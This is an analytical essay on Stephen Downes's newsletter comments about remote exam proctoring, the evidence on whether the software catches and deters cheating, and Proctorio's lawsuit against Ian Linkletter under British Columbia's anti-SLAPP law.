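# Stephen Downes on remote exam proctoring and student surveillance

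## Stephen Downes, his newsletter, and how remote proctoring works

Stephen Downes is a Canadian philosopher and researcher in online learning. Since 2001 he has published OLDaily, a newsletter of short comments on articles about that field. Some of his comments are about remote proctoring, the supervision of an exam over the internet by a person, software or both. Many universities adopted it in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed their exam halls. Students complained about it, some educators campaigned against it, and the proctoring company Proctorio sued one of its critics, Ian Linkletter. Downes's views on all this are scattered across paragraph-long entries, most of them about someone else's article, so readers have to separate his sentences from the ones he quotes to work out what he thinks.

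### A career in online learning

Downes, born in Montreal in 1959, came to the subject from philosophy. The biography on his site, *About Stephen Downes*, lists a BA and an MA from the University of Calgary and doctoral studies at the University of Alberta, completed except for the dissertation. He tutored at a distance for Athabasca University for seven years. Then, as he recalls in *25 Years of OLDaily* (2026), he answered an advertisement for a distance education specialist at Assiniboine Community College in Manitoba. His job became moving the college from printed course packages and telephones to the web, and he also built it a learning management system, software that holds a college's courses, assignments and quizzes. In 2001, after two years at the University of Alberta, he joined the National Research Council, Canada's federal research agency, and stayed until he retired on 8 April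 2026.

In 2008 Downes and George Siemens ran what Downes describes as the world's first massive open online course (MOOC), which anyone could join. It ran on software Downes had written, and its approach came from connectivism, the theory that people know and learn through networks. In 2021 he taught another open course, on the ethics of learning analytics, which is the collection and analysis of data about learners to describe, predict or influence their learning. Downes (2021) announced the course in *Ethics, Analytics and the Duty of Care*, where he mentioned that he had also joined the Council's Research Ethics Board.

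Downes has spent thirty years building software for online courses, and his objections to exam software don't reflect a distrust of educational technology. In *Stephen's Retirement FAQ* (2026), he remembers starting out when people "dismissed educational technology as irrelevant", and he is glad that so much has changed.

OLDaily carries no advertising and charges no subscription. Before he retired, Downes warned that he would keep it going after May 2026 only if readers supported it with donations. Donations fell well short of his target, but he was still publishing at the end of November (Downes, 2026).

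### Reading an OLDaily entry

Downes sends out six to eight entries each weekday. By the newsletter's 25th anniversary, his database held 40,876 posts, most of them links to other people's work with his commentary. Each entry gives the linked article's title, author, publication and date, followed by a paragraph of quotation and comment, and then the link. He settled on this form early. Other people used RSS, a format for syndicating web content, to circulate their own articles, but Downes used it to link to other people's articles and put his commentary in the description. He says of those comments, "I praised, I criticized, I went off-topic, I philosophized."

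The headline over an entry in Downes's newsletter is usually another writer's. Downes once linked to a spring 2020 Vox article by Rebecca Heilweil, so its headline, *Paranoia about cheating is making online education terrible for everyone*, appears at the top of a page on his site. His own comment below it is much calmer about proctoring.

A link in the newsletter does not mean that Downes recommends the argument, either. In *About OLDaily*, he says one of the newsletter's aims is "to introduce the many and diverse voices in our field", and he regularly includes voices he thinks are mistaken. On 31 March 2026, for example, he linked to an essay on critical thinking and said he was "pretty sure" that one of its claims "isn't true at all". When he wants to endorse a passage, he can say so. An October 2026 entry on equity in universities begins "I'll just quote this, with approval", which suggests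 that quotation alone does not signal his agreement. The software developer Ben Werdmuller, in *A quarter of a century of open educational technology*, calls him "part reporter, part advocate", and Downes sometimes does both in the same paragraph.

Entry 63652 in the archive is about ProctorTrack, a program that watches students through their webcams during online exams. The August 2025 date at the foot of the page is only the date of its last update. Most of the entry is a quotation from a *New York Times* article by Natasha Singer, which a University of Oregon blog dates to 5 April 2015, five years before the pandemic.

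Downes writes very little of the entry himself. He describes ProctorTrack as "the service that stares at you through your camera" and adds, "Not surprisingly, students don't like it." The rest is Singer's reporting. A student, Ms. Chao, found the system "sort of excessive", and Singer wrote that ProctorTrack seemed to impose more onerous rules than a live proctor would, such as sitting upright directly in front of the webcam the whole time. Downes's verb "stares" is unflattering, but he does not say that ProctorTrack is excessive or that human invigilators treat students better. He may well have agreed with Singer's article, but the entry does not support attributing either opinion to him.

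An earlier entry on the same product differs in that Downes states a judgement of his own. The entry links to an article that the education analyst Phil Hill wrote in March 2015 about Rutgers University in New Jersey. It takes its title, *Rutgers and ProctorTrack Fiasco*, from Hill, but the opening sentence is Downes's. He sees "the tip of what is looking like an ugly privacy iceberg" and objects that Rutgers not only watches students through their cameras but also charges them for it.

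### Who or what does the watching

Singer's comparison with a live proctor touches on a distinction that people often overlook when they argue about remote proctoring. In live proctoring, a person watches the student over a webcam during the exam and can interrupt. In recorded proctoring, nobody watches during the exam, but the program stores the video and an instructor can look at it afterwards. In automated proctoring, software analyses the video, sound or computer activity and flags moments of the exam that a person should review.

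Browser lockdown restricts what a student can do on the computer without watching the student. Benton's *Online Test-Takers Feel Anti-Cheating Software's Uneasy Glare*, a summary of Singer's article, already distinguished lockdown, live proctors and automated analysis. Of the three, automated analysis had raised doubts about fairness and accuracy. Companies and universities mix the methods. McMaster University in Ontario used automated proctoring for most students in proctored online exams, but arranged for a person to watch over Zoom when a student's registered accommodation ruled out monitoring by artificial intelligence (AI). It did this for 34 students in 2020/21 and 32 the year after.

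### An automated exam, step by step

After a McMaster student complained about an automated exam, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario published an unusually detailed account of how such exams run. *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) describes LockDown Browser and Respondus Monitor, two programs from the company Respondus that universities often use together.

An instructor must first apply to use the software, give a reason and confirm that the students know about it. McMaster then gives Respondus each student's name and course code. McMaster has students sign in through its own course portal so that Respondus would not collect their contact details.

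At the start of the session, the student shows photo identification to the webcam, and Respondus Monitor captures the image. In 2015, ProctorTrack also had students hold their faces and knuckles up to the camera, according to a news digest from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. These checks leave behind a picture of an official document and, in ProctorTrack's case, images of the student's body.

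Some services then require a room scan, in which the student films the surroundings before or during the exam. An essay in Hybrid Pedagogy by a former university educational technologist mentions students scanning their rooms and a car parked outside a library. The footage shows wherever the student lives or works, including belongings unrelated to the exam. A live proctor sees this immediately, while in a recorded exam it becomes part of the video that a reviewer may watch later.

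LockDown Browser then fills the screen with the exam. Until the student finishes, it temporarily changes settings on the student's computer to block internet searches, access to files, copying and pasting, messaging, screen sharing and printing the screen. The program doesn't routinely collect information, apart from the reason a student must give for ending the session early and a record of any request for technical help.

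Several companies use an extension, an add-on to an ordinary browser such as Chrome, instead of a separate browser, and extensions can have wider access. Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021) inspected eight of these extensions in *Examining the Examiners* and found that Proctorio's requested 22 different permissions on the student's computer. Such extensions turn on when a web address matches a certain pattern, and some of the patterns were so broad that an extension could turn on when the student was on a page unrelated to taking an exam.

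Respondus Monitor records video and sound throughout the exam. ProctorTrack kept a red warning band and a small live image of the student on the screen as a reminder of the recording. Balash and colleagues also read the privacy policies of 25 proctoring services. All 25 disclosed that the service accesses the webcam, 21 that it accesses the microphone, and 19 that it records the screen.

The next step, analysis, makes the process automated. The software derives what McMaster called biometric data from the recording: facial expression, the posture and position of the body, the direction of the eyes, and "verbal elements". These data are meant to document when a student may have a forbidden text or phone, or may be talking to someone about the answers. Any finding of cheating is an inference from these measurements. A student who keeps looking below the screen might be reading notes, or might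 be resting their eyes. EdSurge's *Students Protest Anti-Cheating Trackers During Online Course Testing* (2015) gives stretching and looking away from the screen as examples of what ProctorTrack treated as suspicious. Any comparison with an exam hall has to account for how often such inferences are wrong, and for which students.

When the analysis finds something, the software flags it. McMaster instructors receive a spreadsheet summarizing the flags, and the university advises them to review the flags and talk to the student if there is a concern. A flag alone does not mean that anyone cheated. ProctorTrack used blunter labels, rating students as having high or low "integrity".

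Who can watch the recording depends on the university as much as on the software. ProctorTrack supplied instructors with video of the suspicious behaviour. At McMaster, instructors see the flags but can watch the video only if the Academic Integrity Office authorizes it as part of an investigation. McMaster told the Commissioner that this had happened in two cases since 2020, both of which led to misconduct charges. The small number supports the university's claim to restraint, but it also means that the software recorded many people whose video no instructor had reason to watch.

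The proctoring company also has access to the data. Respondus collects it on McMaster's behalf, but the contract also let the company use personal information to improve its own system without the students' consent, and the Commissioner found that this broke Ontario's privacy law. Balash and colleagues found that 18 of the 25 services they studied said in their policies that they passed information to third parties.

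### Growth in 2020 and use since

Remote proctoring already had a market before the pandemic, as administrators saw it as a way to convince students and employers that an online degree was legitimate. Hill, writing on the blog e-Literate, connected the decision at Rutgers with rules on verifying the identity of online students. The pandemic then made exam supervision a problem for nearly all courses. McMaster could no longer seat students in a hall with invigilators. Some of its instructors managed with the tools they had, but the university judged that these would not be enough for every course, particularly in accredited programs such as nursing and engineering, where an outside body may require proctored exams. It assessed the risks of Respondus in June 2020 and contracted with the company for the autumn.

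Proctoring companies encouraged the idea that the value of degrees was at stake. Mike Olsen, the chief executive of Proctorio, warned in The Washington Post of a "corona diploma" that employers might not find credible. His sales forecast for that year was more than 25 million exams monitored at over 1,000 schools.

Balash and colleagues provide better evidence of growth. They counted the reviews that users left for the eight browser extensions in Chrome's online store and found 292 for 2018 and 2019 together and 2,348 by the end of 2020, an increase they put at 720 per cent. Reviews are an indirect measure of use, and the average rating fell to 1.02, when the lowest possible score is 1, so some of the increase may reflect students' anger rather than a rise in proctored exams. But the researchers also cite a 2020 poll by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, in which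 more than half of institutions used remote proctoring and another 23 per cent were planning or considering it. The expansion was clearly large, though 720 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the growth in exams.

Much of this remote proctoring outlasted the closures. McMaster allows the use of Respondus when a course is accredited or mandatory, or when the class size or type of assessment calls for it. None of these conditions has to do with the pandemic. Seneca Polytechnic, also in Ontario, offers LockDown Browser to all faculty and describes Respondus Monitor as the automated proctoring tool that goes with it, according to *Online Proctoring at Seneca*, a page dated 15 June 2026.

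Professional licensing also relies on remote proctoring. Technical failures disrupted California's February 2025 bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, and candidates brought a proposed class action against the proctoring company. According to Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam*, the two sides have asked a federal court to approve a $1.35 million settlement. The company also agreed to run quality checks before it proctors future bar exams.

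## Is watching an exam online different from watching it in a hall?

In about May 2020, under a Vox headline about paranoia and cheating, Downes argued that what students disliked about webcam supervision was mostly true of all exams. He said he had never much liked exams, or proctoring in particular. But he wrote that being tested is itself intrusive, so that objection doesn't apply only to proctoring. He added that someone will watch anyone who takes an exam, "whether in-person or online", and that video surveillance is already common, with "nothing special about exams that would make them the exception".

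Each of the three premises is partly true. Exams do intrude, since they make people show what they don't know, under time pressure, to someone with power over them, but a practice that already intrudes can intrude further. Somebody does watch a supervised exam, though many courses set take-home exams that nobody watches. The premise about surveillance is the weakest, because cameras can be common without being acceptable, and the ones people put up with in shops and stations don't show their bedrooms. Downes has an answer for students who accept an invigilator in a hall but object to being watched at all, but not for those who object to the place, the software or the recording.

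### An objection to exams

Downes had already criticized proctoring twice that spring, although the comment on its own reads as if he accepted it. In March, as universities were closing, he called the advice on locking down and proctoring online tests "counterproductive". He preferred Jim Shimabukuro's idea of essay exams or projects with open books and the open web, which students could submit within 24 hours. A few weeks later, Downes linked to an article by Lawrie Phipps against the rush to buy proctoring systems. Phipps quoted Ken Bauer Favel's suggestion that teachers "start with trusting our students and their desire to learn", and Downes added, "Quite so." Before the pandemic, Downes had liked a proposal to allow everything in an online exam except plagiarism. He thought it would deal with cheating, though checking who was taking the exam might remain a problem.

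Downes was more openly critical after May. In November 2020 he called the proctoring systems "intrusive" and sided with the students protesting against them. He quoted a warning that one student had made 776 head and eye movements in six minutes, and told readers who found this ridiculous that they were not alone. In spring 2021, after several institutions had dropped Proctorio, he called this "the right trend". He thought student anger was not the only cause, because educators had also boycotted a conference that Proctorio was going to sponsor.

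Soon afterwards Downes commented on an article by Matt Crosslin, who has his students make the kinds of things they would make in a job. Downes said that workplaces have no proctoring or plagiarism detection, and no need for them. This is true in the sense that employers can usually judge finished work without watching someone do it. But many employers do monitor their staff, and some professions use proctored licensing exams to decide who may enter. A nurse also has to know some things without looking them up, and a portfolio of projects may not show whether she does.

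Judging by the order of the entries, Downes probably didn't change his mind about exams. He thought they were a poor way to assess people before, during and after the spring of 2020. He was less consistent about whether online exams are worse. In May 2020 he saw nothing special about them, but a year later he supported his approval of the trend with a passage from Duke University's academic integrity guide about bringing "strangers into students' homes or dorm rooms". That objection to remote proctoring doesn't apply to an exam hall.

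### The dispute with Charles Logan

Downes returned to the comparison in a reply to an essay by Charles Logan of Northwestern University. In *Toward Abolishing Online Proctoring*, Logan (2021) wanted universities to abandon the software rather than reform it. Defenders of proctoring say that schools have always watched students, and Logan saw this as an attempt to make the product more palatable. Logan argued that an in-person proctor does not demand to see a student's bedroom, and is not "an unflinching gaze" trained to treat all behaviour as suspicious.

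However, Logan also blamed ordinary teaching. He said online proctoring grows out of "pedagogies of policing and punishment", which he wanted universities to eliminate as well.

Downes said "Fair enough" to Logan's call for new stories about education, but disagreed with most of the essay. He thought Logan had weakened his own point about policing by treating the human proctor as a milder case. Logan had denied that a proctor is an unflinching, suspicious gaze. "Really?" Downes wrote. "That seems to me to be exactly what it is." He argued that online proctoring does extend education's "existing beliefs and practices", a phrase Logan had used only for how the software can look to teachers when universities describe it in neutral terms.

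Downes and Logan were partly talking about different things. Downes was right about the purpose of proctoring, since universities use both invigilators in exam halls and software in students' bedrooms because they expect some students to cheat. Logan was mainly describing how students are treated, which can differ greatly even when the purpose is similar. He also had reason to be wary of the comparison. Downes could use it to argue that exams are harmful because the software is, but a proctoring company can use it to argue that the software is as harmless as an exam hall. In May 2020 Downes hadn't spelled out his conclusion that exams are harmful, so a company could have quoted his comment in its marketing.

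Logan has the better case on the details of how students are watched. An essay on the site FunnyMonkey, by someone who has proctored many exams, lists things that would seem bizarre and out of line if a proctor did them in a hall: tracking where each student's eyes go, counting every glance away from the paper, or telling a student to shine a light on their own face. Remote proctoring systems do or require all of these.

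### A student in a shared bedroom

A student with dark skin may have trouble even starting an online exam. In March 2020 Gavin Gordon, a Black business student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), found that Proctorio couldn't recognize his face. He described what happened in a letter to the student newspaper, The Ubyssey, titled *UBC needs to restrict discriminatory remote invigilation software*. He tried a plain background, more light and different angles. Then his white roommate tried the same check, and the software recognized him at once. Gordon's professor had to switch off the webcam requirement so he could take the exam.

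The roommate's success makes a faulty webcam an unlikely explanation, but one comparison can't show how often Proctorio fails or for whom. In *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens* (2025), Linkletter asserts that face detection fails disproportionately for students of colour. He quotes a UCLA researcher who refers to audits of Proctorio that found the same, but he gives no error rates. Proctorio once promised that its software "eliminates human error [and] bias". According to Logan, the company weakened this to "attempts to remove" within days of an April 2021 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission against such claims.

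Proctoring software can turn a Black student away because it fails to detect her face, which no human invigilator would do. A human invigilator may be prejudiced too, and may suspect a Black student sooner than a white one.

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) explain that Proctorio identifies abnormalities by comparing each student with the group average. A student with a tic may be far from that average even if she works honestly. Logan quotes a Texas student, Bea, who has a hair-pulling disorder that anxiety triggers. The software flagged her for movement and for covering her eyes, and she found explaining this to her professor "nightmarish". An invigilator in a hall might also misread a tic, but the student can mention it beforehand, and watching her for a minute may clear up the doubt. McMaster restores some of these advantages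 by using a person on Zoom for students with certain accommodations.

Proctorio measures sound levels and looks for additional faces, so a roommate who talks or walks past could count against a student. For an exam in a hall, the university provides a quiet room and deals with interruptions, but a student taking an exam online has to provide the room herself, and the less space and privacy she has, the greater her risk. None of Downes's three premises addresses this, and it is the clearest reason to think that the online exam is different in kind.

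He would still be right that the hall may not suit her either. She may worry there about disturbing other people or about who is looking at her, and abolishing the software would leave her with the same exam. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 undergraduates who had taken exams through Proctorio and found anxiety and a fear of being wrongly flagged. Because the survey included only students who had used the software, it can't separate the anxiety the software caused from the anxiety any exam causes, but the fear of a false flag is specific to automated proctoring.

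### Catching cheats and deterring them

These burdens might be worth accepting if proctoring protected honest students. Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands warn that a diploma becomes worthless without reliable tests. To find out whether Proctorio could make tests reliable, they paid 30 volunteers, all computer science undergraduates, to take a mock exam. They asked six to cheat using any technical means they could devise and five to act nervously. The other 19 behaved as they would in a real exam.

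Proctorio gives each student a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It did not single out any of the six cheaters. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one of the six and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students. Several cheaters had used a virtual machine, which runs a second operating system in a window where the student can look things up. Others got help through voice calls, and one used paper notes and his phone. The software did flag the odd screen sizes that virtual machines produce, but it flagged many honest students for the same thing. Even when the researchers adjusted the settings to expose each cheater individually, three of the six stayed out of the top fifth of suspicion scores, the group that another Dutch university recommends reviewing by hand.

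Proctorio did not single out any honest students either, including the nervous ones. This is weak evidence of fairness, because it singled out nobody at all. The nervous students were also just five people acting, which is a poor test of how the software would treat someone with a real tic.

Six cheaters is also a very small sample. If Proctorio caught four cheaters in ten, it would still miss all six about one time in twenty. These students also had unusual technical skill and could plan together, which made them harder to catch. But an earlier, informal test at Twente had found that ordinary cheat sheets were virtually undetectable. When Motherboard asked Proctorio about the experiment, a spokesperson pointed to three other studies with larger samples from several disciplines. The Twente result is good evidence that determined students can beat the software, but it doesn't establish how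 many ordinary cheaters the software misses.

The reviewers' experience is somewhat relevant to the argument with Logan, because they found whole recordings so boring that they lost concentration and skipped to the highlights Proctorio had marked. Human attention wanders, so Downes was wrong to call a person watching an exam hall an unflinching gaze. Human review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds if the software determines which parts the reviewer watches.

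Software that catches few cheats may still discourage people from trying. Most of the Twente students believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, and the researchers compared it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. *Cheating in online courses* (Dendir and Maxwell, 2020) provides better evidence of deterrence, comparing exam scores in two online courses, in microeconomics and geography, before and after webcam recording began in 2018. The courses otherwise kept the same structure. According to Bergmans and colleagues' summary, average scores fell by 10 to 20 per cent, which suggests that cheating had been common.

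Anxiety could explain some of the fall in scores. The Twente researchers also describe an experiment in which unproctored students scored only 3 per cent higher, which Hylton and colleagues, who ran it, attributed to anxiety. But a difference of 10 to 20 per cent is harder to explain that way, and other studies also found higher scores when nobody was watching, so supervision probably does reduce cheating.

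The evidence on whether a webcam deters cheating as well as a hall does is mixed. In a study of 974 economics students by Vazquez and colleagues, unproctored students in a face-to-face course outscored those with a live proctor by 11 to 15 per cent. In the online course, where the proctoring was web-based, the gap was 5 per cent on one exam and 0.8 per cent on another. Web proctoring may have deterred less cheating, or the online students may have had less chance to work together. A study by Weiner and Hurtz of more than 14,000 people found that scores under online and on-site proctoring largely overlapped.

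This evidence is awkward for anyone who, like Downes, wants to start by trusting students. When no one watches an exam, honest students may be competing with people who looked up the answers. Downes's solution is to set work that allows students to look things up. The Twente researchers suggested a less drastic option, in which a person watches a small group live without recording them. They expected this to stop the same casual cheating as Proctorio and miss the same technical cheating.

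### What universities dropped and what they kept

UBC ended up close to the Twente suggestion. In autumn 2020 its associate provost, Simon Bates, defended remote invigilation as a "speedbump" against dishonesty (The Ubyssey, *Fate of UBC–Proctorio relationship up in the air for term 2*). The evidence on deterrence roughly supports that modest claim. But on 17 March 2021 the Senate of the Vancouver campus voted to restrict the software. Faculties had to stop using tools that combine automated recording with algorithmic analysis, unless an external accreditation body required them (Bates, 2021, *Message to the community regarding Senate vote*). The Senate at UBC Okanagan (2021), the university's other main campus, adopted the same restriction eight days later.

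Neither Senate banned supervising exams online. UBC Arts ISIT's *Update on Proctorio & Alternate Exam Technologies* recommended using LockDown Browser with Zoom, so that a person would watch the students. This still puts a camera in the student's bedroom, but it avoids failed face detection and software that counts eye movements. The Senates evidently saw a difference between software and a human invigilator that Downes left out of his May 2020 argument. They also kept the exams, which Downes would prefer to replace.

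UBC has kept paying Proctorio. Linkletter (2025) posted that the university's financial statement for the 2025 fiscal year showed $46,540 spent on the company, and described Proctorio as software that UBC had banned. "Banned" is too strong because UBC makes an exception for accreditation, which could cover this payment. The total doesn't show which courses used the software or how many students it recorded. According to UBC's *Reporting* page, these statements list supplier payments above $25,000, and external auditors do not check them.

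Elsewhere, the trend that Downes welcomed has been uneven. The University of Oregon announced in *AI proctoring tools discontinued after spring 2021* (2021) that it would stop using every proctoring tool that relied primarily on AI. Yet Proctorio is still on the market, and in July 2026 Instructure, the company behind the learning management system Canvas, added a Proctorio course to its training portal (*Welcome Proctorio to the On-Demand Training Services Portal!*, 2026).

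### When AI can write the essay

Generative AI has undermined the alternative Downes preferred in 2020, because a student with a day to write an essay and full use of the web can now have a chatbot write it. In *More than Half of Students Continue to Use AI to Write Papers*, Downes asked why institutions still assign essays when AI can complete them so easily.

Downes doesn't think detection software is the remedy. In the same entry, he criticized an article for repeating the claims of Turnitin, a company that checks student work for plagiarism and AI-written text, without mentioning that AI detectors are unreliable. He also asked why institutions hand students' work to a company that profits from it. In another entry he asked, "What if the AI is wrong?" He wrote that an accused student can sometimes prove the AI wrong, but that it's hard, and described a student who had to produce the editing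 history of his document. Bea similarly had to explain her hand movements. The University of Waterloo in Ontario stopped using Turnitin's detector in September 2025 because of its cost, unreliability and bias, according to a notice that Linkletter quoted.

Downes would change the assessment instead, and has proposed that students and teachers negotiate how to use AI and design assignments, so that students may use AI but get no credit for the work it does. Eventually, Downes expects people to "simply stop 'assessing'" and employers to look at someone's actual professional work, however they produced it.

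Downes made similar arguments between November 2025 and March 2026. He thought a proposal by the open-education researcher David Wiley to deter cheating with random audits was sounder than mass surveillance. But he added that if using AI counts as cheating, "probably whatever you are assessing for is the wrong thing to assess". Commenting on an article about how instructors could clamp down on AI use, he found it disappointing that academics "resort to authoritarianism". He would presumably say the same of moving students back into supervised halls, though his comment doesn't mention exams.

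This dismisses too much. Beginners often need to practise things that AI can already do to be able to tell when it does them badly, and their teachers need some way to check that they have learned. Negotiation doesn't remove the need for checking either, because a teacher who agrees to give no credit for the AI's share of an assignment still has to find out what that share was. Judging people on their professional work does little to help teachers assess students who haven't done any yet, or to help a regulator decide whether a new nurse is safe to practise.

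Downes has accepted that some verification is needed. After reading in an article that students might use AI-enabled browsers to fill in teacher evaluation forms, he concluded that institutions won't be able to block AI submissions, because these will look the same as human ones. He agreed with the article that institutions will need procedures like those banks use to validate a card, with a "chain-of-custody" for what people submit. That fits poorly with his preference for random audits, because a bank checks every transaction and keeps records on every customer to do so. A university that copied the method could turn off the webcams and still collect a detailed log of how each student works.

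## Proctorio's lawsuit against Ian Linkletter and the freedom to criticise

In June 2020 a UBC student complained on Reddit that a Proctorio support agent "went MIA" when the software crashed during an exam. His screenshot of the chat showed the agent writing only "hi". Proctorio's chief executive, Mike Olsen, replied with a transcript in which the agent did help. He wrote "If you're gonna lie bro… don't do it", and pointed out that the company had the whole conversation. Riding (2020), in *Proctorio faces backlash after CEO breaches privacy of UBC student*, reported that the student apologized for an "extremely misleading" post, though he still called Proctorio invasive and thought it was breaking provincial privacy law. Olsen also apologized and took the transcript down.

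Downes thought it should go without saying that Olsen's actions were "profoundly disrespectful". He joked that it is hard to be paranoid about corporate abuses of technology, because some company always turns out to be committing the abuse you imagined. The more specific accusations in his entry are quotations from the blog post *CEO of exam monitoring software Proctorio apologises for posting student's chat logs*, which concluded that Proctorio's staff could read "logs and transcripts of student behaviour" and that the company had no protocols to prevent leaks.

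Proctorio denied any unauthorized access. Its relationship manager, Filip Janic, gave the company's account to a Dutch university, and the campus newspaper, Cursor, published it in *Proctorio denies unauthorized access to data*. Janic said that staff had traced the chat from what the student himself had posted, that the published version was heavily censored, and that employees never have access to data stored during an exam. UBC reviewed the incident and was confident that Proctorio had revealed no private information, though it called the tone of the exchange "regrettable".

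The denial answers part of the blog post, because a support chat is not an exam recording and the incident doesn't show that anyone at Proctorio could watch students' exams. But the company was able to look up a customer's chat and use it against him in public, which is enough to support Downes's own complaint about disrespect.

### Seven links and an injunction

Ian Linkletter, then a learning technology specialist in UBC's Faculty of Education, was among those who criticized Olsen over the chat. He later argued on Twitter that the software distressed and harmed students. In August 2020, to learn more about it, he set up a test course with no students and made himself the instructor. This gave him access to Proctorio's Help Centre, where instructors could watch videos explaining the software. The videos were on YouTube but unlisted, so only people with the link could find them.

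On 23 and 24 August Linkletter tweeted links to seven of the videos, each with a criticism. The Coast Reporter's *US-based exam surveillance company suing UBC employee for speaking out* reproduced one tweet, in which he wrote that the software gives students with private medical conditions a higher "suspicion level". Proctorio disabled the links within hours. On 29 August he tweeted a screenshot of three boxes marked "Video unavailable" on the Proctorio Academy, another site for instructors.

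Proctorio sued Linkletter on 1 September. The next day, without notifying him, it obtained an interim injunction from the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court. The order barred him from downloading or sharing information from Proctorio's instructor sites, or encouraging others to do so. An employee had sworn that Linkletter might publish more if the company warned him. Linkletter found out about the lawsuit when a Vancouver Sun reporter called him.

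Proctorio claimed that Linkletter had infringed its copyright by sharing the videos and had circumvented a technological protection measure, meaning a digital lock on a copyrighted work. It also alleged breach of confidence, the misuse of information received under an obligation to keep it private. According to the Sun's report, *Software company sues UBC employee over tweets involving confidential videos*, Proctorio feared that students might learn to get around the software and that competitors might copy it.

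Olsen said in Vice's *An Exam Surveillance Company Is Trying to Silence Critics With Lawsuits*, "We are not after money; we do not want to silence critics." Fasken, Proctorio's law firm, wrote in its summary *Proctorio asserts legal claim to protect confidential and copyrighted content* (2024) that the company wanted a permanent injunction and a declaration that Linkletter had broken the law. Linkletter's lawyers later told the appeal court that Proctorio had also claimed damages.

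Downes (2020), in *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP*, wrote that the suit against Linkletter was "ostensibly" about the links but "more likely because he has been a vocal critic". Downes had contributed to the defence fund, and Linkletter reported that it raised $32,385 from 477 people in its first week. In another entry, where he also called privacy a "first-world" problem, Downes agreed with the blogger Anne-Marie Scott that the case looked like "an attempt to scare, and a rather hastily executed one at that".

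A third entry is almost entirely quotations. D'Arcy Norman asked what Proctorio could expect to gain in return for losing so much goodwill, and the writer Cory Doctorow urged people to spread the word because the injunction stopped Linkletter from talking. Downes wrote only the introductions to the quotations, but in them he used the phrase "the Proctorio SLAPP" without saying that the label was disputed.

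### How British Columbia screens lawsuits

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that a plaintiff brings more to silence a critic than to win. The plaintiff can succeed even after losing at trial if the legal bills exhaust the critic or frighten other people. British Columbia therefore passed the Protection of Public Participation Act in 2019, which lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss such a case early. Linkletter (2020) requested this dismissal in his October 2020 *Notice of Application*, along with his full costs and damages on the ground that the suit was brought in bad faith.

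The defendant must first show that the suit arises from something he expressed on a matter of public interest. The plaintiff must then show grounds to believe that the claim has substantial merit and that the defendant has no valid defence. The plaintiff must also show that the harm from the expression is serious enough that the public interest in continuing the case outweighs the public interest in protecting the expression. If the plaintiff fails to meet either requirement, the judge must dismiss the case.

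"Grounds to believe" is a low standard. The judge looks for a basis in the evidence and the law that is tenable and reasonably capable of belief, and does not decide who is right. The plaintiff's motive isn't part of this test, so a company that sues out of spite can pass it. A claim can also fail because the harm is trivial, even if the company sincerely wants to protect its secrets. The rulings that followed therefore could not settle whether Downes was right about Proctorio's reasons for suing, although one judge commented on them.

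Linkletter waited sixteen months for a hearing. Proctorio applied to cross-examine him further and to add new evidence, but Justice MacNaughton refused in June 2021. According to Linkletter (2022) in *Stand Against Proctorio's SLAPP*, she held that his private communications and continuing criticism were irrelevant to the case. Proctorio appealed and lost. Proctorio wasn't responsible for every delay. The Ubyssey reported that one postponement followed a lawyer's medical leave and another happened because no judge was available.

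### Why the judges let the case continue

On 11 March 2022 Justice Warren Milman dismissed the circumvention claim and the copyright claim over the screenshot, but allowed the claims over the seven links to go ahead. According to the law firm Cassels (2022), the court had never considered an application of this kind against claims of copyright infringement and breach of confidence.

Milman found that Linkletter had acted from a genuine sense of public duty and without malice, according to a summary of the ruling by Chow, then a law student. Milman also thought that Proctorio had weakened its claim to secrecy by putting the videos on YouTube. But Linkletter had reached them through access meant for instructors, and Proctorio's terms of service restricted sharing. The two sides disagreed about whether he had accepted those terms. Proctorio's communications director swore that first-time users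 of the Academy had to accept them. Linkletter remembered clicking on the invitation but not whether he had to agree to anything, and he pointed out that the links came from the Help Centre, not the Academy. Milman found the evidence strong enough to let the claim continue. He also noted that Linkletter had encouraged others to sign on as instructors, using "a computer you can torch", which suggested that Linkletter knew Proctorio meant the material to be private.

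Linkletter's best argument was that the information was already public. He had listed more than a dozen websites and documents with the same technical details, most of them published by Proctorio's university customers. Milman accepted that much of it was available, but said it was "diffuse and scattered", while the tweets brought it together. He also rejected the defence of fair dealing, an exception in copyright law for uses such as criticism, because Linkletter could have made his point without sharing all the videos.

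If universities had already published the details, Linkletter could have linked to those instead of sharing the unlisted videos. But Proctorio would also have lost very little when he shared the videos. He had a reason to prefer them, because a company's own demonstration is more convincing than a critic's description of it. That reason applies more strongly to the videos that showed the behaviour he objected to than to the rest of the seven.

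Milman also narrowed the injunction, which he thought too broad, so that Linkletter could share anything he had obtained from a public source. The Ubyssey's *Linkletter considering appeal after anti-SLAPP application against Proctorio lawsuit mostly refused* quoted him describing his "enormous relief". Proctorio told the newspaper that the court had agreed its case "was never about silencing his freedom of expression".

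On 19 April 2023, three judges of the British Columbia Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed Linkletter's appeal. In *Linkletter v. Proctorio, Incorporated*, Justice Fenlon (2023) rejected Proctorio's argument that sharing a link is not expression, but found no error that would justify overturning Milman's decision. Milman had called the risks from cheating students and from competitors theoretical, and relied instead on the harm Linkletter did by undermining the "virtual barrier" between material for instructors and material for everyone else. Fenlon gave relatively little weight to either side's interests, because the tweets had done Proctorio limited harm and the public had a limited interest in protecting links that Linkletter didn't need in order to criticize the software.

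Downes quoted the passage on harm and commented, "Sigh". His quotation stops partway through Fenlon's sentence, after the finding that Proctorio "had demonstrated harm" and just before the reason for it. A reader of OLDaily would think that Milman had no basis for finding harm.

The missing reason is not strong, though. The barrier is useful because it keeps students and competitors from learning how the software works, and Milman considered those dangers theoretical. In Proctorio's favour, a company loses something when people with privileged access pass material on, even if nobody exploits it, and Milman thought the harm might have been greater without the injunction. It is a close question whether the harm was "serious enough", in the words of the Act, and Fenlon called the application "particularly challenging".

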